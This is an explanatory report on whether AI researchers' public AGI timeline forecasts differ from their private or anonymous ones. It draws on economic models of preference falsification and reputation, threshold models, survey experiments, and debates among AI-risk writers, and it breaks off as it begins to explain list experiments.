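# Do AI researchers state their real AGI timelines? Public statements and anonymous answers compared

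## Timelines, private views and public statements

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence that could do most or all of people's intellectual work at least as well as they do. Experts disagree about what exactly would qualify, and their estimates of when it will arrive differ by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that some leaders of the most advanced AI companies expect AGI within one to four years, whereas researchers who answered a large survey in 2023 gave a median of 2047 for a closely related milestone.

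Many people suspect that insincerity explains part of this gap. Some suspect that academics privately expect AGI soon but hide it for fear of ridicule. Others suspect that staff at AI companies privately expect it later than they say, but fear how their employer or colleagues would react. It is also possible that nearly everyone is being honest, and that the gap comes from who speaks, what they mean by AGI and how the question is worded. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a few concepts, mostly from economics and survey research.

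### What a timeline is

A person's timeline is their estimate of when AGI will arrive, properly expressed as a probability for each year rather than a single date. Suppose a researcher, Dana, estimates in late 2026 that AGI has a 10% chance of existing by the end of 2029, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2085. The remaining 10% covers later dates and the possibility that AGI never arrives. Her median year is 2040, when the probability reaches 50%, and people usually mean the median when they quote someone's timeline as one number. For a group, "median" can mean the middle one of the members' answers, or the year at which a forecast combining all their probabilities reaches 50%, and the two can differ.

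Dana's most likely single year, the mode of her distribution, is earlier than her median because her forecast has a long tail into the future. A smooth curve through her three points peaks around 2030, though even that year gets only about 5%. So she can truthfully tell one journalist that AGI could be here before 2030, another that she expects it around 2040, and a third that it may not come until late in the century.

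*AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in April 2025, had a date in its title that was earlier than its team's median forecasts. This gap was no sign of dishonesty, since the team had disclosed it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author explained that the median of Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who led the team, had already moved to 2028, and that others on the team had later medians still. They kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode "and because it would be annoying to change". Several newspapers later reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his forecast. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), his group objected that the newspapers had compared the old mode with newer figures based on medians. His median had moved later by about two and a half years, to December 2030.

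A quoted median may be someone's reconstruction of what a researcher believed. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040. Years later, his colleague Eli Lifland, compiling the record, guessed that this "maybe means something like 2070 median".

The term "AGI" is as imprecise as the dates. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Kokotajlo's group uses a higher standard, requiring systems to match or beat the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters often have different stages in mind: the first capable system, probably inside the company that built it; its spread into ordinary products; and its measurable effect on the economy. In their example, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs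 until 2045 may both be right.

Surveys by the research group AI Impacts ask about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour is the point at which every occupation could be fully automated. The two sound nearly equivalent, but in the 2023 survey the median for full automation was 2116, 69 years later than the median for HLMI. Sarma and colleagues attribute this gap in one place to the different definitions and in another to a framing effect, in which the wording of a question changes the answers. They also define HLMI in two ways, as outperforming humans at every task and, following an older survey, as doing most professions as well as a typical human. Large language models drafted most of their text, which they then checked, so the inconsistency may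 be a slip, and people constantly make the same one when they talk about timelines.

### Private belief and public statement

The standard terms for gaps between what people think and what they say come from the economist Timur Kuran. In a passage quoted in the Econlib blog post *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, he defines a private preference as what a person "would express in the absence of social pressures" and a public preference as what the person conveys to others. Preference falsification means choosing a public preference that differs from the private one.

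A timeline, though, is a belief about facts rather than a preference, since someone may dread AGI and still expect it in 2031. Kuran calls the misreporting of such beliefs knowledge falsification. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) applies the term to judgments of risk, which are similar to timelines. In its example, an official who considers a waste spill harmless but speaks of it with deep concern, to avoid charges of insensitivity, falsifies knowledge. If he also endorses a relocation plan that he thinks ludicrous, he falsifies a preference. Likewise, a researcher who expects AGI in 2032 but tells a newspaper 2060 falsifies knowledge, while one who signs a call for a pause in AI development that she privately opposes falsifies a preference.

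Kuran and Sunstein use the term neutrally, though it sounds like an accusation. They point out that society often benefits when an ignorant person in a room of professionals goes along with them. They also treat falsification as a matter of degree. At the extreme, a scientist asserts the opposite of what he thinks. Milder versions include keeping quiet about doubts or presenting mild concern as intense fear. If researchers misstate their timelines, they probably do so mostly in these milder ways. Dana could mention only her 10% year at a company and only her 90% year in a university department, giving each audience a wrong idea of her median without inventing a date.

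Kuran's terms cover misreporting under social pressure. An academic who shortens a timeline to win a grant, or an employee who lengthens one to protect an employer's secrets, also misreports, but for money or confidentiality. "Misstatement" covers all of these cases.

### Four explanations for the same pattern

Suppose nobody in a university's computer science department has ever publicly forecast AGI before 2050. An outsider could explain this in at least four ways.

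Several members may expect AGI around 2035 and, when a reporter calls, answer 2055. That is plain misstatement.

A researcher who expects AGI in 2035 may decline an interview about it. This is self-censorship, which means withholding a view without stating a false one. Kuran and Sunstein say that one motive is to be left alone, since people who depart from the prevailing opinion have to justify themselves at length. If researchers with early dates stay silent, the average of published forecasts is skewed by a selection effect, a distortion that comes from who speaks or answers, even when nobody misstates their view. Selection effects have other causes too. Journalists seek out people with striking views, and people who think AGI is near are likelier to take jobs building it. Lifland says that in 2021 he discounted the opinions of people in AI and AI safety for roughly this reason.

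People in the department may also sincerely expect 2055 because their colleagues do. Kuran and Sunstein distinguish two ways a group influences its members. Under reputational influence, a person considers what the community will think of him if he doesn't endorse its position. Under informational influence, a person with little evidence of her own treats the community's position as evidence. Informational influence can build into a cascade, in which each new believer makes the belief more credible to the next, and the result may be a confident consensus based on very little evidence. It can also stay local, so that two communities settle on opposite views. Lifland gives a candid example. His median moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, and though he no longer remembers exactly why, he thinks it was at least partly from "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". His new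 estimate was sincere, so he would have given 2035 to both an anonymous survey and a newspaper that summer.

The disagreement may instead be about what "AGI" means. The department may expect systems by 2035 that a company engineer would call AGI, but reserve the term for something it expects twenty years later.

These explanations can reinforce each other. Kuran and Sunstein argue that when some people misreport their beliefs, others take the reports as evidence and come to believe them, so private opinion moves towards a public opinion that was partly insincere. A survey taken late in this process would find no gap between public and private answers, even though social pressure had helped to produce both. Earlier in the process, while many people are still hiding their views, the likely result is pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group misjudge what most members privately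 think. Researchers who privately expect AGI soon may each believe that none of their colleagues do.

### Who hears the answer

Researchers try to learn private views by limiting who knows what each person said. An answer is anonymous if even the people who collect it cannot link it to a person. It is confidential if they can but promise not to reveal the link. A remark is off the record if the listener, typically a journalist, knows who the speaker is and agrees not to publish it, or at least not under the speaker's name. A remark is on the record if it is made in public under the speaker's own name.

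Confidential interviews are not anonymous, because the interviewer hears each answer. Econlib describes confidential interviews with 1,452 students at Northwestern University and the University of Michigan, in which 88% said they had at some time pretended to hold more progressive views than they did in order to succeed socially or academically. Social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that one expects others to approve of, may have affected those answers. The question also asked whether students had ever done this, so a single instance years ago counts. A high figure of this kind shows that misstatement is common but gives little indication of how far any particular stated opinion is from the person's real one.

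A list experiment lets respondents admit something sensitive without revealing it to the interviewer. Survey researchers split respondents at random, show one half three harmless statements and the other half the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I have given a journalist a later AGI date than I believe", and ask only how many apply. If the averages are 1.4 and 1.6, the difference implies that about 20% of the second half counted the sensitive statement. The estimate is noisy, and it can't show which respondents those were.

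Private conversation is weaker evidence than it seems, because people may adjust what they say to their listeners there too. Kuran and Sunstein describe a graduate student who plays down a toxic spill to her sceptical advisers and exaggerates it to reporters, and they note that both versions could be insincere. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that some researchers at AI companies keep predicting the early automation of AI research "both in public and in private discussions". This counts a little against the idea that company staff secretly hold long timelines. But the same caution applies, because the group is describing people it respects, who were talking to forecasters well known for short timelines, and it adds that many other researchers expect longer ones.

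### The four claims

The opposite of each familiar accusation is also possible. Academics might exaggerate how soon AGI will come, to attract attention or funds. Company staff might play down how soon they expect it, to avoid alarming the public or disclosing what their employer has built. Each of the four claims implies that public dates are either earlier or later than private ones, and each would need its own evidence.

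| Claim | Public dates compared with private ones | What one would have to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Academics hide short timelines | Later | Academics give earlier years anonymously than under their own names, or those who never speak publicly turn out to expect AGI sooner than those who do |
| Academics overstate short timelines | Earlier | Academics give later years anonymously, above all those who are seeking press coverage or money |
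| Company staff hide long timelines | Earlier | Staff give later years in anonymous polls than in named statements, or the silent staff expect AGI later than their outspoken colleagues |
| Company staff play down short timelines | Later | Staff give earlier years anonymously, or companies plan internally for earlier dates than they announce |

The best test would ask the same people the same question, with the same definition of AGI, once in public and once anonymously, at about the same time. Timing matters because forecasts change. Lifland's median moved from 2050 in July 2022 to 2031 in April 2025, then to 2035 that November, so an old interview and a new survey answer can differ by many years without any concealment. Averages can also hide differences between public and private answers. If half of a department adds five years in public and the other half subtracts five, both claims about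 academics are true and the department's average does not change.

Evidence this clean is rare. The usual comparison is between named company staff and anonymous researchers elsewhere, and a hypothetical example shows how little of the gap between them need be misstatement. Suppose company staff on the record give a median of 2030 for AGI as their company defines it, and academics in an anonymous survey give 2050 for a stricter definition. Suppose also that when both groups are polled anonymously on the company's definition, the staff give 2033 and the academics 2042. Then 8 of the 20 years between the original estimates come from the definition, and 9 are sincere disagreement between the groups, including any influence that members of each group have had on one another. Misstatement accounts for at most the remaining 3 years, and for less if the staff who talk to reporters were already more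 optimistic than their colleagues.

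## Why researchers might misstate their timelines

Researchers need a motive to misstate their timelines, since saying what they don't believe is at least uncomfortable. In Kuran's economic model, people misstate their views to win the approval of those around them, and in Stephen Morris's, an honest expert does so to keep people listening to her advice. Under either model, a researcher might give a date earlier or later than the one they believe, depending on the audience.

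### What a speaker gains and loses

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Kuran describes three things a person weighs before taking a public position. Intrinsic utility is the value of the outcome itself, such as the policy a government adopts after hearing from the public. Reputational utility comes from how others treat someone who takes that position. Expressive utility comes from speaking one's mind, which people give up when they hide their views.

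Rasmusen (1996), in *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies*, gives an example using a scale from 0 to 100. A man privately favours 30, but society would treat him best if he declared 70. If he cares little about reputation, he says 30. If he thinks he can't affect the outcome and doesn't much mind hiding his view, he says 70. Usually he declares a number in between.

The same scheme applies to timelines. Suppose Dana's median is 2040 and her university department approves of 2060. Her discomfort grows with the square of the gap between her stated and private dates, and her department's disapproval grows with the square of the gap between her stated date and 2060. If disapproval counts three times as much as discomfort, the answer that minimizes the two combined is 2055. If she moves to a start-up where the approved date is 2028, that answer becomes 2031, although her private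 view hasn't changed.

In this version, people misstate more the further their view lies from the one their workplace approves. Academics with short timelines and company staff with long ones are then the most likely to do it, as the two familiar accusations suppose. But a group's median doesn't change when members shift their stated views towards it. If five members of a department of 21 are like Dana, and the department's private median is 2060, all five can say 2055 and the public median will still be 2060, though the spread will be narrower. Comparing public and anonymous medians could therefore miss a good deal of insincerity, unless the department approves of a date that most of its members don't privately believe.

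Kuran's *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), an earlier version of the theory, leaves the outcome out of a person's choice of what to say, because one ordinary person has almost no influence on what happens to a society. The same is true of most researchers, whose interviews will not change AI policy. Rasmusen objects that in small groups one speech may be decisive, and that a speaker who knows this may exaggerate or conceal how extreme his position is. A chief executive addressing investors or a famous scientist briefing a minister is in that situation. So the people whose timelines newspapers quote most often also have the strongest tactical reasons to adjust them.

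### Why one person's silence can keep nine others silent

The effect of a public statement on someone's reputation depends on how many others have already taken the same side. In Kuran's model, each political camp rewards its supporters, and a bigger camp rewards them more. Each person therefore has a threshold, the level of visible support for the other side at which switching becomes worthwhile.

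Suppose ten researchers in a laboratory all privately expect AGI by 2035, but none has said so publicly. Each has a different threshold, from 0 to 9, for the number of colleagues who must speak before she will. The researcher with threshold 0 speaks first, which prompts the one with threshold 1, then the one with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have spoken.

If the second person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first researcher still speaks, but everyone else is waiting for at least two others, so the process stops there. A visitor would conclude that the laboratory has one enthusiast and nine sceptics, although private opinion has not changed and the average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

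The example is a small version of one by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who used groups of 100. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the general rule that, for everyone to join, more people must be willing to act than are already acting at every level short of full participation. In the altered laboratory, the rule fails when one person has spoken, because only that person has a threshold of 1 or less.

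They also found that the result changes when people behave a little inconsistently. They replaced the fixed threshold with a probability of acting that rises as the number of participants approaches and passes the threshold. At one of their settings, a member of a group of 100 who needs two others to act first has about a 45% chance of acting when only one has. Groups that would have stalled at one participant can then grow, and most of the unpredictability in Granovetter's model disappears. This weakens any theory in which hundreds of researchers share a view and all keep it secret for years, because sooner or later several will reveal it in public, for example on a podcast. It weakens the theory less if nearly everyone is waiting for a majority to speak first, since a few disclosures won't create one.

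People's public positions depend as much on what they expect others to do as on what others have done. In one of Kuran's examples, everyone publicly supports the government. If people come to believe that more than 20% back the opposition, public support shifts until everyone backs it, but a belief that 15% do leaves public support unchanged in the end. A well-publicised anonymous survey could shift researchers' stated timelines in the same way, by showing them that more colleagues agree with them than they thought. The survey would then change the public statements that people later compare with it.

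Public forecasts also depend on who speaks first. Kuran argues that those who privately preferred the Shah of Iran most strongly stayed on his side longest because they found it hardest to pretend otherwise. By the same logic, the first academics to say publicly that AGI would arrive soon would be those who expected it soonest, and a journalist who collected early named forecasts would get a skewed sample even if every speaker was sincere. Kuran also warns that after public opinion turns, people who were content with the old order have a reason to claim they always opposed it. So a professor's recollection in 2026 that he had privately expected rapid progress since 2015 is weak evidence of what he believed in 2015.

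Kuran's account of Iran includes a misstated timeline. In 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini told the public that the monarchy was about to collapse, but that spring he told close associates that the Shah would manage to quell the unrest. The Shah left the country in January 1979, so Khomeini's public forecast was right and his private one wrong. Likewise, whether AGI arrives on a company's announced date will tell us little about whether its staff believed the date when they announced it.

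### Why an honest adviser might shade her advice

People in Kuran's model misstate their views for their own benefit. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) showed that an adviser without a selfish motive may do it too. In its example, a social scientist who is not racist has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. The policy maker she advises has the same aims as she does, but he cannot be sure of hers. If she gives her real opinion, he will think she is more likely to be racist and discount her advice on other policies. She may therefore recommend affirmative action so that he will listen to her later.

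The same thing can happen with timelines. A minister who thinks AGI is as likely as not to arrive within ten years asks an expert whether it will. The expert has evidence that points to the correct answer 80% of the time. The minister thinks there is a 75% chance that she is honest and a 25% chance that she is a promoter who wants money for AI and will say "yes" whatever the evidence.

If the expert and the minister will never meet again, an honest expert has no reputation to protect and reports her evidence. Only an honest expert would say "later", so a minister who hears it believes her and puts the chance of AGI within ten years at 20%. If he hears "soon", he puts it at 68%, rather than the 80% he would choose if he were sure she was honest.

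If they will meet again, her answer also affects how far he trusts her. Suppose that he expects honest experts to report their evidence and promoters always to say "soon", and that after ten years everyone can see whether AGI has arrived. His estimate of the chance that she is honest, which started at 75%, then becomes:

| Her advice | AGI arrived | AGI did not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| "Soon" | 71% | 38% |
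| "Later" | 100% | 100% |

Saying "soon" hurts her reputation even when she was right, because a promoter would have said the same, and saying "later" improves it even when she was wrong. The minister cannot check a forecast of several decades in time to be useful, and hearing "soon" simply lowers his estimate to 60%.

An honest expert who cares about future meetings with the minister may therefore say "later" when her evidence points to "soon". But once honest experts start avoiding "soon", anyone who still says it looks even more like a promoter, so promoters start avoiding it too. Morris proves that if the honest expert cares enough about her reputation, the only equilibrium is what economists call a babbling equilibrium, in which the minister learns nothing from either answer.

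Reputation also has benefits in the model. It restrains the promoters, which Morris calls the discipline effect, and it helps the decision maker find out who is honest, which he calls the sorting effect. Whether these benefits outweigh the loss of honest advice depends on the model's parameters. This complicates the usual view that anonymous answers are the true ones, because an anonymous survey frees the honest expert to say "soon" but also lets the promoter exaggerate without risk.

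Russell Golman's *Acceptable Discourse* proposes that people feel pressure to express popular opinions because others judge their values by the opinions they express. Although a timeline is a prediction, a listener may take "2030" as a sign that the speaker sympathises with AI companies, or with campaigners against them, and "2070" as a sign that she doesn't care about the risks.

Which way experts shade their timelines depends on whom the audience distrusts. The minister was on guard against promoters, so honest experts shaded towards "later". At a meeting of campaigners for AI regulation, people may worry more about industry lobbyists who say "later" to keep regulators away, so an honest expert there is tempted to say "soon". Experts may also benefit from defying the approved view. *Careerist experts and political incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2015) shows that in some circumstances unbiased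 experts deliberately take an unpopular stance for the sake of their reputation.

### Academics

The usual explanation for academic caution is the field's history. AI has gone through several "winters", in which funding and interest collapsed after researchers failed to deliver what they had promised. In 1982, Japan's government launched the Fifth Generation project to achieve AI through massively parallel computing. The project cost about $400 million, and ten years later the *New York Times* described it as fizzling out. Researchers who lived through such episodes have reason to think that predictions of early success damage the whole field when they prove wrong.

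The same project gave others a reason to exaggerate. American companies formed a research consortium in response, and the US Defense Department began its own large programme. The 1992 *New York Times* article reported that some American computer scientists said privately that colleagues had perhaps overstated the Japanese threat to get more government support. They were describing other people's motives, but this is one of the few cases in which academics said their own field talked differently in public and in private, and the exaggeration was towards faster progress. Early dates have also accompanied large grants. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted that his project would simulate a human brain by 2019, and the European Union gave the Human Brain Project €1.3 billion.

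Both skeptics of AI and people who warn about it have faced ridicule. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in a RAND paper that the AI techniques then popular could not lead to general intelligence. He later recalled that his AI colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology "dared not be seen having lunch with me". Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, disagreed with Dreyfus but made a point of eating with him. Half a century later, critics called people who warned about advanced AI "megalomaniacal", "alchemists" and "AI weenies". Those insults were mainly about fear of AI, but they relate indirectly to timelines, because few people worry urgently about a technology they expect to be decades away.

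Peer review probably leads researchers to omit their timelines more often than to misstate them. Reviewers can't check a prediction about 2035 as they can an experiment, so a sensible researcher leaves it out. When the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus argued with researchers on Twitter in 2018, a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind told him that he should ideally make his case in submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, rather than in the *New Yorker*. A researcher who follows that advice may never publish a timeline.

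Researchers face different incentives outside academic journals. Journalists, think tanks and parliamentary committees want experts who say that something important is coming and offer to help people prepare for it. They also want confident sceptics to argue the other side. Rasmusen makes a related point against Kuran's account of expressive utility. If people cultivate individuality by differing from others, someone who privately holds the common view may gain by publicly claiming the opposite. Tenured professors can misstate their views in either direction with little risk to their careers. A doctoral student who needs a reference from a sceptical supervisor and hopes for a job at an AI company has reasons to give each of them a different AGI date.

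### Company staff

Equity is the most obvious reason for company staff to give early dates, because shares in an AI company are worth more if investors expect AGI soon and expect that company to build it. This could matter a great deal to chief executives, whose forecasts influence investors and recruits. For most staff, equity should matter less than relationships at work. Kuran's point about negligible influence applies here too, since an engineer's conference remarks will hardly affect the share price but may affect how her manager and colleagues treat her.

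Equity can also bias forecasts without anyone lying. Researchers who own shares in an AI company have a reason to find optimistic arguments convincing, and they would give the same early dates in an anonymous poll as in a press interview.

A shared outlook among colleagues discourages researchers from stating a different timeline until enough others have done so. If ten engineers privately expect AGI around 2050 but their company's leaders speak of 2029, each may wait for the others to speak first, and newcomers may take the silence for agreement. Recruitment strengthens the effect, because it is easier to recruit people to a project described as the most important in history than to one described as a good software business.

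Pressure to give later dates is easier to overlook. A researcher who has seen an unreleased model may have good grounds for an early date but no permission to discuss them, and competitors could learn something from the date alone. One commenter on Taylor's essay gave the Space Shuttle as an example. The official American justification, that it would save money, didn't make sense, so the Soviet Union inferred that it must have a secret use and built a copy. Staff may also play down AGI to avoid attracting regulators or to reassure business customers, who may prefer to hear about dependable tools when deciding whether to sign a five-year contract.

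Another commenter proposed a partial solution to secrecy. A researcher could publish her full probability distribution, say what share of it rests on arguments she won't disclose, and explain the rest. This would reveal little to rivals and help outsiders tell whether she has confidential reasons or no reasons, though they would still have to trust her about the undisclosed part.

Most academics and engineers can avoid bringing up their timelines, which is usually easier than giving a false date. Kuran assumes that people who support neither party get no reputational benefit, because parties treat independent minds harshly. That assumption suits a revolution better than a computer science department, where nobody has to declare a timeline. Company leaders are the main exception, since reporters ask them all the time. So the models give more reason to expect selective silence among ordinary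 researchers and to look for misstatement among the few whose forecasts affect policy or money.

### Who claims that others are hiding something

Writers on AI risk made these accusations well before the current wave of company forecasts, and they disagreed about who was concealing what. One of the best-known essays is "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI announced the essay in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017).

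Yudkowsky cites experiments in which psychologists let smoke into a room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with others who stayed calm responded much less often. He concludes that people hesitate mainly because they fear looking foolish, and that a fire alarm works by making it socially acceptable to leave. He argues that there will be no such signal for AGI because each piece of evidence will be open to dispute, and that people who wait for permission to take the matter seriously will wait until it is too late to do much.

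In terms of thresholds, a fire alarm makes speaking less risky for everyone at the same moment, and everyone knows it. Yudkowsky's essay gives a plausible reason why academics who privately worry about AGI might not say so, but it is weaker evidence that they privately expect AGI soon. His argument is about whether people act, and it applies both to someone who thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in twenty years and to someone who expects it in five. His prediction has also been only partly right. Leaders of major AI companies now publicly forecast AGI within a few years, so fear of looking foolish hasn't silenced them, and they didn't need a single event that everyone accepted as an alarm before speaking.

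A more basic objection is that many researchers may have no settled private timeline to conceal. Kuran assumes that a person has a private view and then chooses a public one. But someone who has never thought carefully about AGI will still write down a year on a survey form, and may give a reporter a different year a month later without lying either time. This makes it much harder to infer hidden beliefs from survey answers, and the problem probably applies more to academics in unrelated areas of AI than to company staff, who discuss timelines at work.

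"Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy" (2023), by Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who were then running the AI company Conjecture, more directly accuses people in AI safety of lying. Leahy and Alfour wrote that too many people in the field had told them that stopping progress towards AGI would be desirable but was politically infeasible, and that these people therefore advocated milder measures in public to be taken seriously. They call this lying when it predictably leaves the public with false beliefs. They add that each person who keeps quiet makes it harder for the next one to speak.

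The behaviour they describe resembles that of Morris's honest adviser, who shades her advice to remain credible, and the last point is a threshold argument. But the essay is mostly about policy, so in Kuran's terms it alleges falsified preferences, not falsified timelines. Its evidence is private conversation, which readers cannot check, and the authors were campaigning for the policy they said others secretly favoured. They may have mistaken polite or passing remarks for agreement.

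Many readers objected that leaving something out isn't lying. A follow-up essay, *On Lies and Liars*, rejects this and expresses particular disappointment with a reader who argued that witnesses swear to tell "the whole truth" precisely because omissions aren't lies. The distinction matters for measurement because comparing a person's public and anonymous dates can reveal a false statement but not an omission.

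Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued in 2019 that the distortion is mostly in the other direction, toward short timelines. Her essay "The AI Timelines Scam" describes an AI organisation that claimed AGI would probably come within twenty years, that many of its reasons were secret, and that disclosing them would bring AGI sooner. A colleague she told about this called it "a really good lie" because nobody could disprove it. Taylor argues that optimistic forecasts attract funding, that fear of rivals attracts more, and that the field punishes its critics. She worried about the effect on the public and on executives, citing a figure that 73% of tech executives expected AGI within ten years.

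Despite the title, Taylor thinks self-deception is more common than conscious lying and that many people are sincerely confused. Under this report's definitions, much of what she calls a scam is therefore biased belief, which anonymous surveys wouldn't expose.

Her evidence about critics is also weaker than it first appears. She quotes researchers who attacked Marcus for claiming credit, offering no alternative and going to the press. One of them, Zachary Lipton, replied under the essay that she had quoted him slightly out of context and that he was considerably more sceptical than Marcus about AGI arriving soon. Taylor added a note linking to his reply and acknowledged that some of Marcus's critics were promoting long timelines. The exchange shows that researchers dislike criticism through the press, and that dislike could suppress early forecasts as easily as late ones.

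Other commenters disputed the direction of the bias. One said long timelines were the dominant view among AI researchers, who associated short ones with hype and feared another loss of funding. This commenter listed public statements by Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and others that AGI was far away. Another argued that universities and nonprofits have even stronger incentives than businesses to describe a new technology as extremely dangerous. Scott Alexander, who now writes Astral Codex Ten, said most of the people he knew with short timelines worked for nonprofits. He thought Taylor could have written an equally compelling essay "proving" a bias towards long timelines. Taylor denied that she could have done so honestly, but accepted that there was some pressure towards mainstream opinion, including medium and long timelines.

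Her essay also shows how good intentions can create a selection effect. Taylor wrote that she would have published a substantially different essay, or none, if she had believed the technical arguments for AGI arriving soon. A commenter pointed out that someone who finds those arguments weak can say so freely, whereas someone who finds them strong may keep quiet for fear of helping others to build AGI. Taylor reported that a respected person in the field had discouraged her from discussing the technical arguments in public for that reason. If many people behave this way, published arguments will lean towards long timelines even without any fear of ridicule.

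In 2025 a commenter who had been sceptical in 2019 returned to the discussion and wrote that she had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical impact. The people promoting AI, whatever their incentives, had been right that others underrated it. That is a fair criticism of forecasts made in 2019, but it doesn't show whether the promoters believed what they were saying. Taylor's argument about incentives could be correct even if the forecasts prove right, as Khomeini's did.

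Alexander suggested that a better way to settle the direction of the pressure would be to survey AI researchers about what they would feel uncomfortable saying. The survey would need to ask academics and company staff the same question, and to ask about both 2030 and 2060, since asking only about early dates would miss any pressure against giving late ones.

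## Experiments on what people say in public and in private

Kuran's and Morris's models explain why a researcher might publicly give a date that differs from the one they believe, but not how large the difference would be. An experimenter can measure it by asking a group of people the same question on the same day and randomly choosing which of them expect an audience. Random assignment makes the two halves' private views the same on average, so a systematic difference between their answers must come from the audience. Economists and political scientists have done this many times, mostly with political opinions.

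### Students who expected other students to see their answers

Luca Braghieri's *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (2024) compared what 1,699 University of California undergraduates were willing to say in private and in public. Of these, 320 took part at Santa Barbara in 2019, 551 at Santa Barbara in 2022, and 828 at San Diego in 2023. They rated their agreement with fifteen statements on a scale from 0 to 10. Ten statements concerned subjects sensitive on campus, such as removing Confederate statues or paying reparations for slavery. The other five concerned subjects on which Braghieri expected no social pressure, such as import tariffs and school uniforms. He had already surveyed other students to learn which answers they considered more acceptable.

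Just before the ratings, a computer assigned each student at random to a private or a public group. Braghieri (2023), in *PC 3*, his registration of the San Diego wave, gives the wording. Students in the private group read that about 200 other students would see only aggregate results, and that not even the research team would match answers to names. Students in the public group read that those 200 students would see individual answers, and that they didn't need to type their names because the laboratory's system already had them. The San Diego students then saw their first and last names on the screen. This was partly a bluff, because Braghieri removed the names before passing the answers on, as he explains in an earlier working paper with the same title (Braghieri, 2021).

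In the 2019 wave, the public group's answers to the sensitive statements were 0.24 standard deviations closer to the approved end of the scale. (The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread.) The estimates were smaller in the larger sample. Across all three waves, the effect on each of the eight sensitive statements common to them was between 0.05 and 0.13 standard deviations, according to Braghieri's online appendix. This is partly because the 2019 figure is for an average of ten statements, which varies less between people than a single statement does, so the same shift is a larger fraction of a standard deviation. Still, the appendix's model of the combined answers from all three waves gives an effect of only 0.11 for the sensitive statements and 0.01 for the neutral ones. Only the statement about racial microaggressions had an effect clearly distinguishable from chance on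 its own, but all eight moved in the approved direction, which is stronger evidence.

Expecting peers to see their answers moved students' responses to the eight statements by 0.11 to 0.33 points out of 10 on the original scale, or 0.21 on average. In the private group at San Diego, Democrats differed from independents and Republicans by an average of 1.8 points on the same statements, more than eight times as much. If the same holds for timelines, a gap between named company staff and anonymous academics reflects differences between the two groups more than anyone's candour.

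In 2019, public and private answers differed more among moderates and conservatives than among liberals, so the ideological gap between the two groups was one and a half times as wide in private as in public. Liberal students were already near the approved end of the scale and had less room to move. But when Braghieri checked this in the 2023 data, the statements on which most Democrats chose the extreme answer did not show the largest partisan differences, so the limits of the scale probably don't explain the whole pattern. The larger differences among moderates and conservatives fit the prediction from Kuran's model that people misstate their views more the further they are from the approved view.

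### Why a small average shift can still hide a lot

Braghieri also measured how much a listener could learn from the answers. He used each student's ratings of the sensitive statements to predict whether the student was a Democrat. Given one Democrat and one other student, his model picked out the Democrat 82% of the time in the private group and 75% in the public group. When he used the statement about transgender athletes to predict who had given money to a charity that supports them, accuracy was 83% in private and 73% in public. Barbara Orlando puts the overall loss of information at 30 to 50% in *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, her summary of the study for Bocconi University, where Braghieri teaches.

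Braghieri attributes this large loss from such a small average shift to differences in how much people care about their image. If every academic added exactly five years to their private date, a reader could subtract five to recover it. But if some add fifteen years and others add none, a public date of 2055 could come from someone who believes 2055 or from Dana, who believes 2040, and the reader can't tell which. Braghieri calls this scrambling and distinguishes it from pooling, in which people with different private views all give the same approved answer. Scrambling is harder to notice because the public answers remain varied. So even if public and anonymous timelines had nearly the same average, an expert's public date might still be a poor guide to what that expert believes.

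In a separate experiment, Braghieri showed students the public group's answers and paid them for accurate guesses about the private group's. The students guessed the average shift fairly well, but most failed to identify political ideology as the main factor in who had shifted. The most common guess, that white and male students had shifted more than others, was false. Orlando adds that students who were not reminded of social pressure tended to take public answers at face value. AI researchers who suspect their colleagues of hiding their timelines could likewise be right that some do but misidentify which ones.

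Braghieri's private answers may not fully reflect what students believed, since some may have doubted the promise of anonymity. The pressure on his public group was also mild, because their answers would be exposed to only 200 students, most of whom they didn't know. Being quoted in a newspaper might have a bigger effect. Both problems would make his estimate of the gap between public and private answers too low.

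Public and private answers can also converge when people learn that their view is common. The economist Stefano Fiorin's dissertation describes an experiment in which researchers offered people a bonus if they authorised a donation to an anti-immigration organisation. People who expected the surveyor to see their choice accepted less often than people who expected anonymity. The difference disappeared when participants thought Donald Trump was more popular, either because of information from the researchers or because he had just won the 2016 election. Academics who were embarrassed to give an early AGI date in 2016 may be less so now that heads of large companies do it routinely, so evidence of a gap can become outdated.

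### How a list experiment works

Braghieri's design shows how answers change with the audience, but the private group still had to trust him. A list experiment requires less trust, because respondents report only how many statements on a list apply to them, not whether the sensitive one does.

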